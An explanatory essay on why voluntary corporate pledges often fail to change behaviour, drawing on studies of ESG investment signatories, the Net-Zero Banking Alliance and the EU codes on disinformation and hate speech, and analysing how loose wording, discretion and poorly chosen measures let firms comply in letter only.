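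ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020) describes a study by Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon, who found that signatories' funds took in an extra 4.3% per quarter over the six quarters after they signed. The inflow did not depend on a fund's earlier ESG score, and on average the funds' scores did not improve afterwards. Clients evidently invested because managers had signed, without checking what the funds held, much as shareholders accepted empty explanations under the British code.

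*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern when it compared the ESG scores of shares held by signatories and other institutions around the world. Outside the United States, signatories had better scores than non-signatories. American signatories had similar scores at best, and those that had recently performed poorly, sold to the general public or joined late had worse scores than non-signatories.

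Those firms have the most to gain from a better image. A manager who has been losing clients, or who sells to people with little time to inspect a portfolio, can benefit from the PRI's name without buying different shares. The study has no direct evidence of motives, but the pattern is easier to explain by incentives than by wording, because signatories everywhere had accepted the same principles.

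Gibson Brandon and colleagues also used the annual reports that signatories sent to the PRI. They divided signatories into those that said they applied ESG fully, partly or not at all, and then looked at what each group held, as one of the researchers explained in the trade publication FOW (2023). *Responsible Institutional Investing Around the World* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team, found that American investors who reported partial use had worse scores. Because the principles set no minimum, a signatory that reported partial use and held a worse portfolio than its competitors had still kept the letter of its promise, while one that reported no use of ESG had not.

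ESG scores are an imperfect test of whether investors kept to the spirit of the pledge. The PRI also asks investors to be active owners, which can mean buying shares in a badly run or polluting company and pressing it to improve. A fund that did this well might have a low score for years. The better record of signatories outside the United States also doesn't prove that signing changed them, because investors who already held higher-scoring portfolios may have been more willing to join. Kim and Yoon's comparison of funds before and after signing addresses that problem more directly, and it found no improvement on average.

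### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks' climate pledges were more specific. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme and had nearly 150 members at its peak. Each promised to align its lending and investments with net zero emissions by 2050. It also had to name the industries it would tackle first and, within 18 months of joining, set intermediate targets for 2030 or sooner. The targets covered "financed emissions", the greenhouse gases released by the companies and projects a bank funds. Deutsche Bank, for instance, set targets for oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel.

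A bank can lower its financed emissions by lending less to polluters or by persuading them to pollute less. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) looked for both in *Business as Usual*, using the European Central Bank's records of loans to companies in the euro area. To study lending, they measured how much loans to the industries banks had targeted changed, relative to loans to other industries, after the banks joined the alliance. They then compared this with the same measure at banks outside the alliance.

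In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that member banks reduced credit to the industries they had targeted, but not by more than banks that had made no commitment. A member could therefore announce a real cut that its pledge had probably not caused. The 33/50 programme needs the same comparison with outsiders, because firms that never joined also cut their discharges.

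In the later version, Sastry and colleagues could rule out, with 95% confidence, any additional cut of more than 2.6% in lending to targeted industries, and any of more than 4% in lending to mining, which includes coal, oil and gas. Members did not charge polluting firms higher interest rates, nor did they increase their funding of renewable power projects faster than other banks.

They found no sign that members had persuaded their borrowers to change. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely than others to set an independently validated emissions target after their bank joined. The borrowers' emissions did not fall significantly either, according to verified data from the EU's carbon market. Still, members' ESG ratings from MSCI, a firm that rates companies for investors, rose substantially after they joined. The banks that joined tended to be larger and to lend more to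 polluting industries, much as the chemical firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier.

These results cover European banks over a short period, as the alliance was three years old when the paper came out. A bank may also reasonably keep lending to a steelmaker that needs money to replace its furnaces. But the short period does less to excuse borrowers' unchanged targets, because a company can set a target long before it can rebuild a plant.

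Evidence from poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) is based on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices than those that had not, and firms that borrowed from signatories were more likely to make green investments. These results may differ from the European findings partly because the survey asked banks about their practices, while Sastry and colleagues tracked loans and emissions. Banks that were already greener may also have been more likely to sign.

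Members could satisfy the alliance's immediate requirements by setting targets on time and reporting their own progress. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report, but Sastry and colleagues found it unclear whether a bank that missed its targets would face any sanction. Banks also chose what their policies covered. According to The New Republic, Barclays pledged to stop financing shale drilling in Europe and the United Kingdom but not in the United States. A bank can keep such a pledge and still finance shale drilling in the United States, where more of it takes place.

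#### How the alliance ended

When outsiders tried to make the commitments stricter, some members threatened to leave. In 2022 a UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges set strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. American banks warned that they might quit because of the legal risks. Republican politicians were also arguing that banks that coordinated their climate policies might be breaking competition law.

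Banks began leaving the alliance in earnest in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The departures spread from the United States to Canada and beyond. In April 2025 the alliance issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility, as Argus Media reported in *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). But in August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left.

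The alliance's closure does not show that every member was insincere. Some faced a real legal threat, and any bank could keep its own targets after the alliance closed. But banks had a reason to belong while membership improved their reputations, and they could leave without penalty once it increased the risk of lawsuits and political attacks. Members could set their first targets for as late as 2030, so many had no target due before the alliance closed.

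## What did social media companies do after signing European codes of conduct?

Google, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and TikTok all signed both versions of a European code against disinformation, and the second version was much more exact than the first. This allows a closer comparison of loose and exact wording than the chemical programmes did. The companies wrote far more detailed reports under the second version, but more than half of their answers still lacked something they had agreed to supply.

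### The 2018 code

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, convened a forum to draw up the code. Online platforms and advertising associations wrote the text. The Sounding Board, a separate group of journalists, fact-checkers, academics and campaigners, could only comment on it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign, in October 2018. Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

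The code defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that someone spreads for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Its 15 commitments covered the advertising that funds disinformation, political advertising, fake accounts, tools for users, and help for researchers.

The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* left much to companies' discretion. Companies would make "commercially reasonable efforts" not to take money from websites that consistently misrepresented themselves. They would share data or work with researchers in some other way "if relevant and possible". Their disclosures about political advertisements "could include" who had paid and how much. Several promises were about inputs rather than results, such as investing an unspecified amount in technology to give reliable information more prominence.

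Each company also chose which commitments to accept and could withdraw from any at any time. The preamble allowed "different approaches to accomplishing the spirit of the provisions", so companies could decide for themselves what the spirit required.

Before anyone had signed the code, *The Sounding Board’s Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018) objected that it had no meaningful commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement. The opinion concluded that the code was "by no means self-regulation".

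### What the companies did in the first year

The companies made some real changes. Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, the main platforms began labelling political advertisements in the EU and set up public libraries of them. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), Facebook carried about 444,000 political advertisements in the EU between March and September 2019, worth €31.5 million. The libraries let researchers look up how much advertisers had spent, but the search tools were limited. Facebook's "paid for by" label also disappeared when a user shared an advertisement.

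Other figures are less informative about disinformation. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but that number does not show how many remained, and it could rise because people were creating more of them. Companies also counted action against ordinary deceptive advertising, which the code's definition of disinformation excluded. EUbusiness reported that EU commissioners found "little insight on the actual impact" in the companies' first annual reports.

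Some promises produced very little. The companies had agreed to make "reasonable efforts" to find ways of disclosing "issue-based" advertisements, which concern subjects such as health or the environment rather than a candidate. Those efforts were supposed to include a working definition of the term, but only Facebook developed one.

The signatories broke another promise outright. They had agreed to choose an independent organisation to review their annual reports, but never managed to appoint one. The Commission called this a breach of the code. The only possible sanction was expulsion by the other signatories, who had all failed in the same way.

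The Commission's monitoring may have influenced where the companies made progress. From January to May 2019 it checked their work on advertising, political transparency and fake accounts, the three areas most relevant to the elections. The companies made more progress there than on helping users and researchers, which the Commission was not following as closely. The same companies had made all these promises in similarly loose language, so the wording does not easily explain the difference. However, the promises also differed in how well they suited the companies' interests, since removing fake accounts can improve a platform and giving researchers data may help them find fault with it.

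### Tighter wording in 2022

After its 2020 assessment, the Commission published guidance on strengthening the code. In June 2022, 34 organisations signed a new version, including Google, Meta (Facebook's parent company), Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. Brookings counts 44 commitments and 128 specific measures in it.

Most measures required companies to answer set questions in writing (qualitative reporting elements) and supply particular numbers (service-level indicators). For example, the 2018 code had asked companies to adopt "clear policies" on automated accounts and enforce them, while measure 14.2 of the new version required them to publish their policies against manipulative techniques and report how often they had acted against those techniques in each EU country. The reporting form listed 12 techniques, such as using fake followers.

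Under *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022), the companies still chose their own commitments, but had to explain why any they left out were irrelevant to their services. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule for British company boards. They could also still leave the code without a penalty. Avaaz, a campaign group that had itself signed the code, complained in *EU Disinformation Code* that several of the indicators did not specify which numbers the platforms had to provide.

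### What the first reports contained

The platforms published their first reports under the new code in early 2023, totalling 859 pages. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, checked them against the code one measure at a time. For each measure, two coders independently recorded whether any of the required written information or numbers were missing. They also scored the whole response 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). The lead researchers settled disagreements by going back to the reports.

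| Company | Measures with incomplete written answers | Measures with incomplete numbers | Average score (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

The coders marked a written answer as incomplete if it omitted even one relevant point, and marked numbers as incomplete if the company had used an unsuitable method to calculate them, so these percentages do not mean that the companies left half the form blank. Twitter, however, did leave many sections empty and seemed to have copied other answers from its website. Elon Musk had bought the company in October 2022, and it withdrew from the code in May 2023.

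Scores also varied by subject. Political advertising scored highest, averaging 2.2 with no missing numbers, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of those measures, saying they banned political advertisements. Mündges and Park did not test whether the companies enforced these bans, but they cite earlier research that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

Support for researchers scored lowest, averaging 1.6. Companies gave incomplete written answers for 83% of these measures and incomplete figures for 89%. They had also lagged in this area under the 2018 code, so they were still reluctant to share data even after the wording became more exact.

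#### Answering without supplying what was asked

Companies sometimes answered a different question from the one on the form. When asked for tools that help people think critically about what they read, Instagram described a campaign to teach young users about privacy settings and screen time. Companies also often described a policy when they should have explained how they carried it out.

Others offered assurances instead of evidence. When asked about its labels on fact-checked posts, Meta wrote "we know this program is working" but gave little evidence for this. The code also required companies to design such labels in line with current scientific evidence. Meta said it worked closely with fact-checkers and misinformation experts but did not explain how their advice had shaped the labels.

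A company could also supply genuine data of little use. The only public source of real-time YouTube data that Google listed was Google Trends, which shows what people search for. Researchers studying disinformation would learn more from data on which videos YouTube had removed or recommended. Google also combined its payments to fact-checkers worldwide with its support for those in the EU, so readers could not work out how much European fact-checkers had received.

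Some companies left out figures or counted in questionable ways. Microsoft gave figures for only four of the 12 manipulative techniques and said it could not calculate the rest, although most of them could occur on its professional network, LinkedIn. It measured fake followers by counting the fake accounts that had followed someone, so an account that followed 500 people counted once. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, or about one in 15,000. Mündges and Park considered this implausibly low and noted that Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%.

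The study assessed what companies reported, so a company that did good work but described it poorly could score badly. The scores also involved some judgement, and the signatories had acknowledged in the code that their first reports might need improvement. Still, the new wording of the 2022 code made omissions visible by specifying what each answer had to contain, though it did not prevent them. Researchers could not have carried out this kind of count without those requirements.

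### A second assessment in 2024

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that helps to monitor the code, examined the companies' reports for January to June 2024. Two reviewers assessed each of seven services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok (Botan and Meyer, 2025, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*). They rated how complete the reports were on eight commitments concerning users, researchers and fact-checkers and, where possible, checked the companies' claims against outside sources. EDMO also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about how useful the companies' efforts had been.

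Of the 32 compliance ratings in the summary, 12 were low, 16 partial and four high. Microsoft received a low rating on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer cautioned that its services pose different risks from those of the other companies. Google and TikTok received two high ratings each, but the detailed assessment lists one of TikTok's as partial. No company received a high rating for how it governed access to sensitive data or for giving fact-checkers the information they needed.

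The companies often reported what they had done without showing whether it had worked. Google reported how many people its fact-checking panels had reached but gave little information on whether the panels changed those people's behaviour. TikTok did somewhat better by reporting how often users decided not to share a video after seeing a warning. Botan and Meyer found a "clear gap" between the companies' commitments and the evidence that outsiders could verify. Outsiders therefore often had to take the companies' word for what they had done, though this does not prove that the companies failed to act.

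The expert survey suggests that good paperwork did not always mean useful help. The reviewers gave TikTok a high rating for access to data because it had published clear documentation and figures on researchers' applications. But the experts rated its data access poor overall, and one researcher said its data did not match what could be collected directly from the site. Meta's compliance rating was only partial, yet the experts rated its data tools excellent overall.

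These opinions come from small groups. Only 35 people gave valid answers about research, and they mentioned TikTok's tools twice. The survey ran while Meta was announcing changes to its work with American fact-checkers, which may have affected what European fact-checkers thought of the company. Many respondents had contracts with Meta.

The 2023 and 2024 assessments used different scales and covered different sets of measures, so they cannot show whether reporting improved. Both describe voluntary reporting, because the code became part of the EU's Digital Services Act only in July 2025, after signatories had a chance to revise their commitments.

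### The platforms' side

Detailed reporting costs money, and companies that don't sign avoid the expense. The Commission also acknowledged that stricter action by signatories might push people who spread disinformation to other platforms, as had happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Signatories of the 2018 code often reported one total for the whole EU instead of separate figures for each country. They defended the code's loose indicators by saying that their businesses differed, which was a reasonable point, since a figure that is useful for assessing a video app may be much less useful for a search engine. But differences between services do not explain the lack of figures for each country.

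Free expression is a more serious concern, because most disinformation is legal. The 2018 code stated that companies should not adopt policies of deleting lawful posts just because they were thought to be false. But it gave users no way to appeal if a platform wrongly hid their posts or suspended their accounts, which the Commission counted among the code's failings. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 criticised the process for encouraging companies to follow the authorities' unstated wishes to avoid harsher regulation. If loose wording leaves companies guessing what officials want, they may remove too much as well as too little.

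It is also hard to measure how much disinformation people see. The 2022 signatories agreed to develop "structural indicators" that would show whether the code was reducing disinformation, with the first set due within nine months. According to Mündges and Park, the working group produced no usable proposal in that time. In a pilot study, the company TrustLab searched platforms for terms linked to false stories and recorded what share of the results contained false or misleading information. TrustLab could then compare platforms, but the study covered only three countries, and people mostly see posts in personalised feeds rather than in search results.

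Consultants working for the Commission had earlier suggested recruiting a representative group of people in each country and tracking, with their consent, which news sources they used. Without a measure like this, nobody could tell whether a company that met every reporting requirement had reduced disinformation.

### The hate speech code

An earlier European code covered something easier to define and count. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the Commission on a code to counter illegal hate speech, and other platforms joined later. The law already determined which posts were illegal. The code also set a simple target, which the legal journal eucrim describes as assessing most reported posts within 24 hours.

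Outside organisations used an agreed method to test the companies in repeated rounds, reporting posts to the platforms and recording what happened. CMS's *Seventh evaluation of the Code of Conduct* says 36 organisations from 21 countries took part in the 2022 round. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives the average results for that round and the two before it.

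| Year | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

These results let outsiders see whether the companies were meeting the target, which they could not do for most of the disinformation code. But the target measures only speed, so a company could meet it by reviewing every report within a day and rejecting them all. It also does not cover illegal posts that nobody reports, or whether the company tells users what it decided. In 2021 the Commission named poor feedback to users as a main weakness, though feedback improved the following year.

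The removal rate gives some idea of what the companies decided, but a higher rate is not always better, since some reported posts may have been legal. The figures for the worst content are more troubling. In 2021 the companies removed an average of only 69% of reported posts that called for murder or violence against particular groups.

Individual companies also moved in different directions. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) shows that Instagram's removal rate rose from 42% to 66.2% in a year and Twitter's from 35.9% to 49.8%, although the overall average fell. In 2022 only TikTok got faster at reviewing reports, with 91.7% reviewed within a day, up from 82.5%.

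The average fell by 26 percentage points in two years but was still well over half in 2022, so on average the companies met the target while doing much worse than before. Individual companies may still have missed it, and the averages are not perfectly comparable, partly because the testers included TikTok for the first time in 2021. Even so, an exactly worded, countable target and continued outside testing were not enough to keep the companies as fast as before.

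## Which words let a company comply without changing?

The European hate speech code had an exact target, and outside organisations tested whether companies met it. The 2018 disinformation code had few exact targets, and companies interpreted most of its terms themselves. Calling the second code "vague" conflates how much its wording specified with who decided what it meant. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates the two by describing agreements along three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. The paper is about agreements between states, but the dimensions also fit company pledges.

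### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues define obligation as how firmly an agreement legally binds those who sign it, so every voluntary commitment scores low, whatever verbs it contains. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, notes that even "shall" creates no legal obligation in a non-binding text such as the Copenhagen Accord on climate change. The wording still matters to the public, because a company that wrote "we will" cannot easily deny having made a promise.

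Precision is how clearly the text specifies what a signatory must do. The most precise texts leave only narrow questions of interpretation, while the least precise leave nobody able to tell whether a signatory has complied. For example, a North American trade agreement required governments to "provide for high labor standards".

A precise rule can still be weak. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. That instruction would slow them to 40, while a limit of 55 would not slow them at all. The researchers add that drafters can use precision to create exceptions and loopholes. For most rules, though, they expect general wording to lead people to interpret the rules in their own interest.

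Delegation is how much power the signatories give someone else to interpret and apply the agreement. It can make up for loose wording. The Sherman Act, an American competition law, bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without listing them, and courts have worked out case by case what the phrase covers. Most voluntary commitments have no court or similar body, so the parties decide for themselves what the rules require of them.

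An agreement can be strict in some respects and loose in others. Project Merlin named an exact sum, but the banks promised only to be willing to lend it. According to the Bank of England's *Publication date of 2011 Q1 'Project Merlin' lending data* (2011), the Bank's role was to publish the banks' combined figures, so readers could not tell from them whether any one bank had met its own share.

### Eight features that open a gap

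People who write technical standards use a fixed set of verbs to show how binding each provision is. In the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), two bodies that publish international standards, "shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" gives permission. Diplomats also take the choice seriously. Bodansky recounts that the last issue settled in the Paris climate talks was a "shall" that had slipped into the text where negotiators had meant "should".

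Company pledges often follow a firm verb with a weak one. Signatories of the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* "commit to use reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosing issue-based advertisements. A company could keep that commitment without disclosing any advertisements, or even devising an approach. The code was firmer where its drafters wanted it to be, committing companies to hold an annual event and not to prohibit good-faith research on their platforms. Some AI pledges have the same weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* pointed out that the White House accord signed by leaders of six companies in September 2026 sets out what they "believe" each company "should" do.

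A clause that lets a company decide when its promise applies weakens the promise, even if the verb is strong. Project Merlin's exception for the banks' commercial objectives was so broad that Tax Research UK's *Project Merlin's lending commitment is this* (2011) called it the only relevant clause in the agreement. An exception does less damage if someone other than the party making the promise decides when it applies. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights when "necessary in a democratic society", but a court supervises their use of that exception. Most arms control treaties, by contrast, let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

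Companies can also promise inputs instead of outcomes, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care's management practices. ISO/IEC's rules illustrate the difference with a table, which could be required to have four wooden legs (a design requirement) or to pass set tests of stability and strength (a performance requirement). A manufacturer could meet the design requirement with a table that collapses.

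Under the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, companies set their own targets. ISO/IEC's rules similarly let suppliers of complex products choose certain values and simply declare them, but not for health and safety requirements.

A narrowly scoped commitment covers only part of the problem. Barclays' pledge on shale drilling, for example, did not cover the United States. A commitment can also leave out those who would have to act. Trade associations signed the 2018 disinformation code without binding their members. They promised only to tell members about the code and encourage them to join it or respect its principles, "as appropriate".

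A favourable baseline or measure makes an ordinary result look like an achievement. The 33/50 programme used an early starting date, and the Merlin banks measured gross lending. Merlin's overall target was also only 6% above the 2010 lending figure in Clifford Chance's *UK Political Update* (2011), and 2010 was already a poor year.

If a promise has no deadline, a company that has done nothing can say it has not finished yet, as Responsible Care members could for the programme's first seven years.

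Finally, a right to revise lets a company change a promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The platforms cut back their commitments under the 2022 disinformation code shortly before those commitments became subject to yearly independent audits. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* counted the measures accepted by 11 services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The average per service fell by 31%, from about 77 in 2022 to 53 in January 2025. TikTok kept some of its promises to fact-checkers only on condition that similar services did the same.

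### Tightening an invented pledge

To see how these features work together, take an invented pledge from an invented chemical company: "We will, where appropriate, work to reduce harmful emissions from our plants." The company released 1,400 tonnes of toxic chemicals in 2020 and 1,000 tonnes in 2025, when it made the pledge. It could satisfy these words by doing any of the following:

- deciding that reductions are not appropriate at any of its plants
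- asking an engineer for a memo on possible reductions, then filing it
- repairing one leaking valve
- releasing less of one chemical that it considers harmful and more of another that it does not

The table tightens the pledge one step at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Change to the wording | Evasion it closes | Evasion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "where appropriate" | Deciding that no plant is suitable | Writing the memo |
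| Replace "work to reduce" with "reduce" | Writing the memo | Repairing one valve |
| Add "by 30%" | Repairing one valve | Counting reductions made since 2020 |
| Add "from their 2025 level" | Counting old reductions | Postponing the work indefinitely |
| Add "by the end of 2030" | Postponing the work indefinitely | Deciding that few chemicals are "harmful" |
| Replace "harmful emissions" with "total releases of all chemicals on the national register" | Choosing a convenient definition | Selling a plant or hiring a contractor to do the dirtiest work |
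| Include contractors, and take any plant sold out of the 2025 figure too | Moving emissions to another owner | Cutting the heaviest releases and leaving the most toxic |
| Weight each chemical by its toxicity | Cutting only the milder chemicals | Switching to a harmful chemical that is not on the register |

The baseline makes a large difference. A 30% reduction from the 2020 level would bring emissions down to 980 tonnes, so the company would have to cut only 20 tonnes more. A 30% reduction from the 2025 level would require a cut of 300 tonnes, to 700.

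The company could then reach 700 tonnes by selling plants that together release 300 tonnes. The new owner might run them as before, leaving total pollution unchanged. Taking those plants out of the 2025 figure lowers the starting point to 700 tonnes and the target to 490, so the sale doesn't count towards the 30% cut.

Weighting by toxicity changes which chemicals the company has to cut. Suppose its 1,000 tonnes consist of 990 tonnes of a mild solvent and 10 tonnes of a metal that is 1,000 times as toxic per tonne. Cutting 300 tonnes of solvent meets a 30% target based on weight, but it lowers the toxicity-weighted total only from 10,990 to 10,690, or by less than 3%. Even if the company stopped releasing the solvent, the weighted total would fall by 9%, so it could not reach 30% without cutting the metal as well.

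The changes in the table would not prevent every evasion. The company chose the 30% target itself, and may have done so because it could meet it by replacing old equipment it already planned to replace. It also estimates its own releases and can choose a method that makes them look smaller. An independent auditor could catch false estimates but could not make an easy target harder. The company could also abandon the pledge in 2029. Promising never to revise it would not prevent this, since that promise would also be voluntary, but a duty to publish the old and new wording side by side would make the change easy to notice.

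Tighter wording can also remove a legitimate exception. "Where appropriate" might have exempted a plant where the only way to reduce emissions would raise the risk of an explosion. The company could keep that exception by naming it in the pledge and letting an outside engineer decide when it applies.

### Vagueness, discretion and the wrong measure

The evasions in the invented pledge come from three faults. We can tell them apart by imagining that an impartial judge has the text and all the facts and is asked whether the company has complied.

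A commitment is vague if its wording is too unclear for a judge to decide whether a company has kept it. "Harmful" is vague until someone lists the chemicals or says how to test for harm. The remedy is to define the term or let an outsider interpret it, as American courts do with the Sherman Act. When LinkedIn dropped several of its commitments in 2025, it said that they were difficult to audit and that terms such as "media literacy" were too open to interpretation. Democracy Reporting International disagreed because the code attached specific questions and indicators to each commitment. LinkedIn had accepted the same terms in 2022, when no outside auditor was going to interpret them.

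Parties bound by a text may want more precise wording when an outside body will interpret it. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority, so it pressed for "clear, precise, and specific" definitions of each crime. Abbott and colleagues use this case to show that loose wording can let a court, rather than the signatory, decide what the text requires.

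A clearly worded commitment can still give the company discretion over whether to act, and anyone judging compliance then has to accept the company's decision. For example, a company might promise to fit a filter at every plant where its board votes to do so. This requires nothing until the board votes, and defining "filter" would not change that. The remedy is to let someone else decide, or to limit the grounds on which the company can refuse.

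If the judge finds that the company complied but the purpose has still not been served, the pledge uses the wrong measure. Merlin's overall target, which was set in gross lending, had this fault. The banks met it, and a better definition of gross lending or a stricter auditor would only have made that more certain. The government needed a different measure, such as net lending. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left how much an agreement demands out of their three dimensions, so those dimensions do not capture this fault.

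A measure closer to the purpose has its own drawbacks. In their drafting rules, ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements but warn that drafters may accidentally leave out an important feature, and that the tests can be long, complicated and expensive. Net lending also depends partly on how much businesses want to borrow, so a bank could miss a net target because its customers chose to pay off their debts.

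## Why would a company sign a promise and then do little?

Loose wording lets a company comply with a pledge without changing much. The company has a reason to sign and then do only the minimum when appearing to keep the pledge brings most of the benefit and costs much less than carrying it out.

### How one company's accident harms its competitors

Companies in the same industry share a reputation, because outsiders often cannot tell which of them are careful. Barnett and King cite several studies that measured the cost of sharing one. When one drug company recalled a product, the combined share value of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

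Governments and campaigners also hold companies responsible for problems across their industry. The US government could not work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Campaigners against poor working conditions singled out Nike and Starbucks, although their suppliers were no worse than those of their rivals. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at the oil company Amoco complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers". A company therefore cannot fully protect itself by behaving well.

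Barnett and King found that in the American chemical industry, an accident at one firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, then less harm once the industry had a self-regulatory body. They measured the harm from each accident, so fewer accidents would not explain the improvement.

### Free riding and adverse selection

If the industry's reputation improves, a company that spent nothing benefits along with one that rebuilt its plants. Benefiting from a group's efforts without sharing the cost is called free riding. A free rider can stay outside the scheme or sign and do little. Trade associations have few ways to stop free riding. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties firms can agree to impose on each other.

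Large companies have less reason to free ride. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it could gain from improving it even if others contributed nothing. General Electric also made chemicals, but the public did not generally think of it as a chemical company. King and Lenox measured how well known each firm was by asking business students which names and brands they recognised, and found that larger, better-known and more specialised firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

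Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint emissions target to avoid a tax. They found that some firms have a reason to take part even though others free ride. A voluntary scheme can therefore survive without every firm doing its share.

A scheme may also attract poor performers, a problem known as adverse selection. A heavily polluting company is more likely to face lawsuits, inspections and protests, so it gains more from a respected label.

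Membership helps to hide companies that do little. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to tell which ones were serious. When good and bad performers adopt the same code, they look alike, an effect that King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Membership can also protect a company after an accident, because the company can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This protection lasts only as long as outsiders find it hard to measure what members do.

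The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, but King and Lenox found no sign that they rushed to join between 1991 and 1996, or that cleaner firms left. Many of the dirtier firms may have been in the programme simply because they already belonged to the trade association. Dirtier firms also had the most to learn from other members, which would be an honest reason to join.

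Some scholars think informal pressure can overcome these problems. A chief executive may feel embarrassed when peers compare results in a private meeting. Codes can change what managers consider normal, and members can teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year, partly for these purposes. Its members still improved no faster than other firms, which suggests that such pressure was too weak on its own, at least for pollution.

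### Heading off a law

A pledge can also benefit a company by making a costly law less likely, which economists call pre-emption. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that consumers have to spend time and money to organise politically. If companies restrain themselves enough, consumers have less to gain from a law and may decide a campaign isn't worth the effort.

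Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their toxic releases when the threat grew. Voluntary action to pre-empt a law can therefore benefit the public, although companies have no reason to do more than it takes to prevent it.

That may be quite little. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked how strongly people supported strict laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described voluntary programmes and asked again. The programmes varied in whether companies used 30% or 70% recycled material in their containers, and in whether half the companies or all of them took part.

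Modest programmes reduced support for strict laws in all three groups. In simulations based on these results (Malhotra, 2019), the side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary programme, 16% when all companies joined a modest one, and 4% when all joined a demanding one. The modest programme achieved about four fifths of the reduction that the demanding one did.

The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to recruit every company, and loose wording makes it easier for reluctant companies to sign. But the companies in these experiments did what they had promised, so the results show only the value of modest promises that companies keep. Participants were also reacting to short descriptions, while real legislators face lobbying and competing priorities.

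*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) sets out the competing hypothesis that companies that act voluntarily draw attention to a problem and so increase support for a law. If so, a pledge is much less useful to the industry.

A pledge may delay a law even if it doesn't prevent it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A company can gain from several more years without a law even if it expects the law to pass eventually.

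### A worked example

Suppose an industry acts as a single company and wants to minimise its expected costs. The figures in this example are invented. Fulfilling the purpose of its pledge would cost £10 million, while literal compliance would cost £1 million, enough for a written policy and an annual report. A new law would cost the industry £20 million. The law has a 60% chance of passing if the industry makes no pledge and a 30% chance if it appears to have kept one.

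| Choice | Cost of acting | Expected cost of the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | 60% of 20 = 12 | 12 |
| Literal compliance | 1 | 30% of 20 = 6 | 7 |
| Substance | 10 | 30% of 20 = 6 | 16 |

Meeting only the letter of a promise costs a company less than either keeping it in full or making no promise. Keeping it in full costs the most, so an industry that expected to have to do so would not sign.

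Spending 1 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the law by more than five percentage points, while spending 10 has to lower it by more than 50. Loose wording keeps the cost of literal compliance low. If tighter wording raised that cost from 1 to 6, signing would cost as much as making no pledge.

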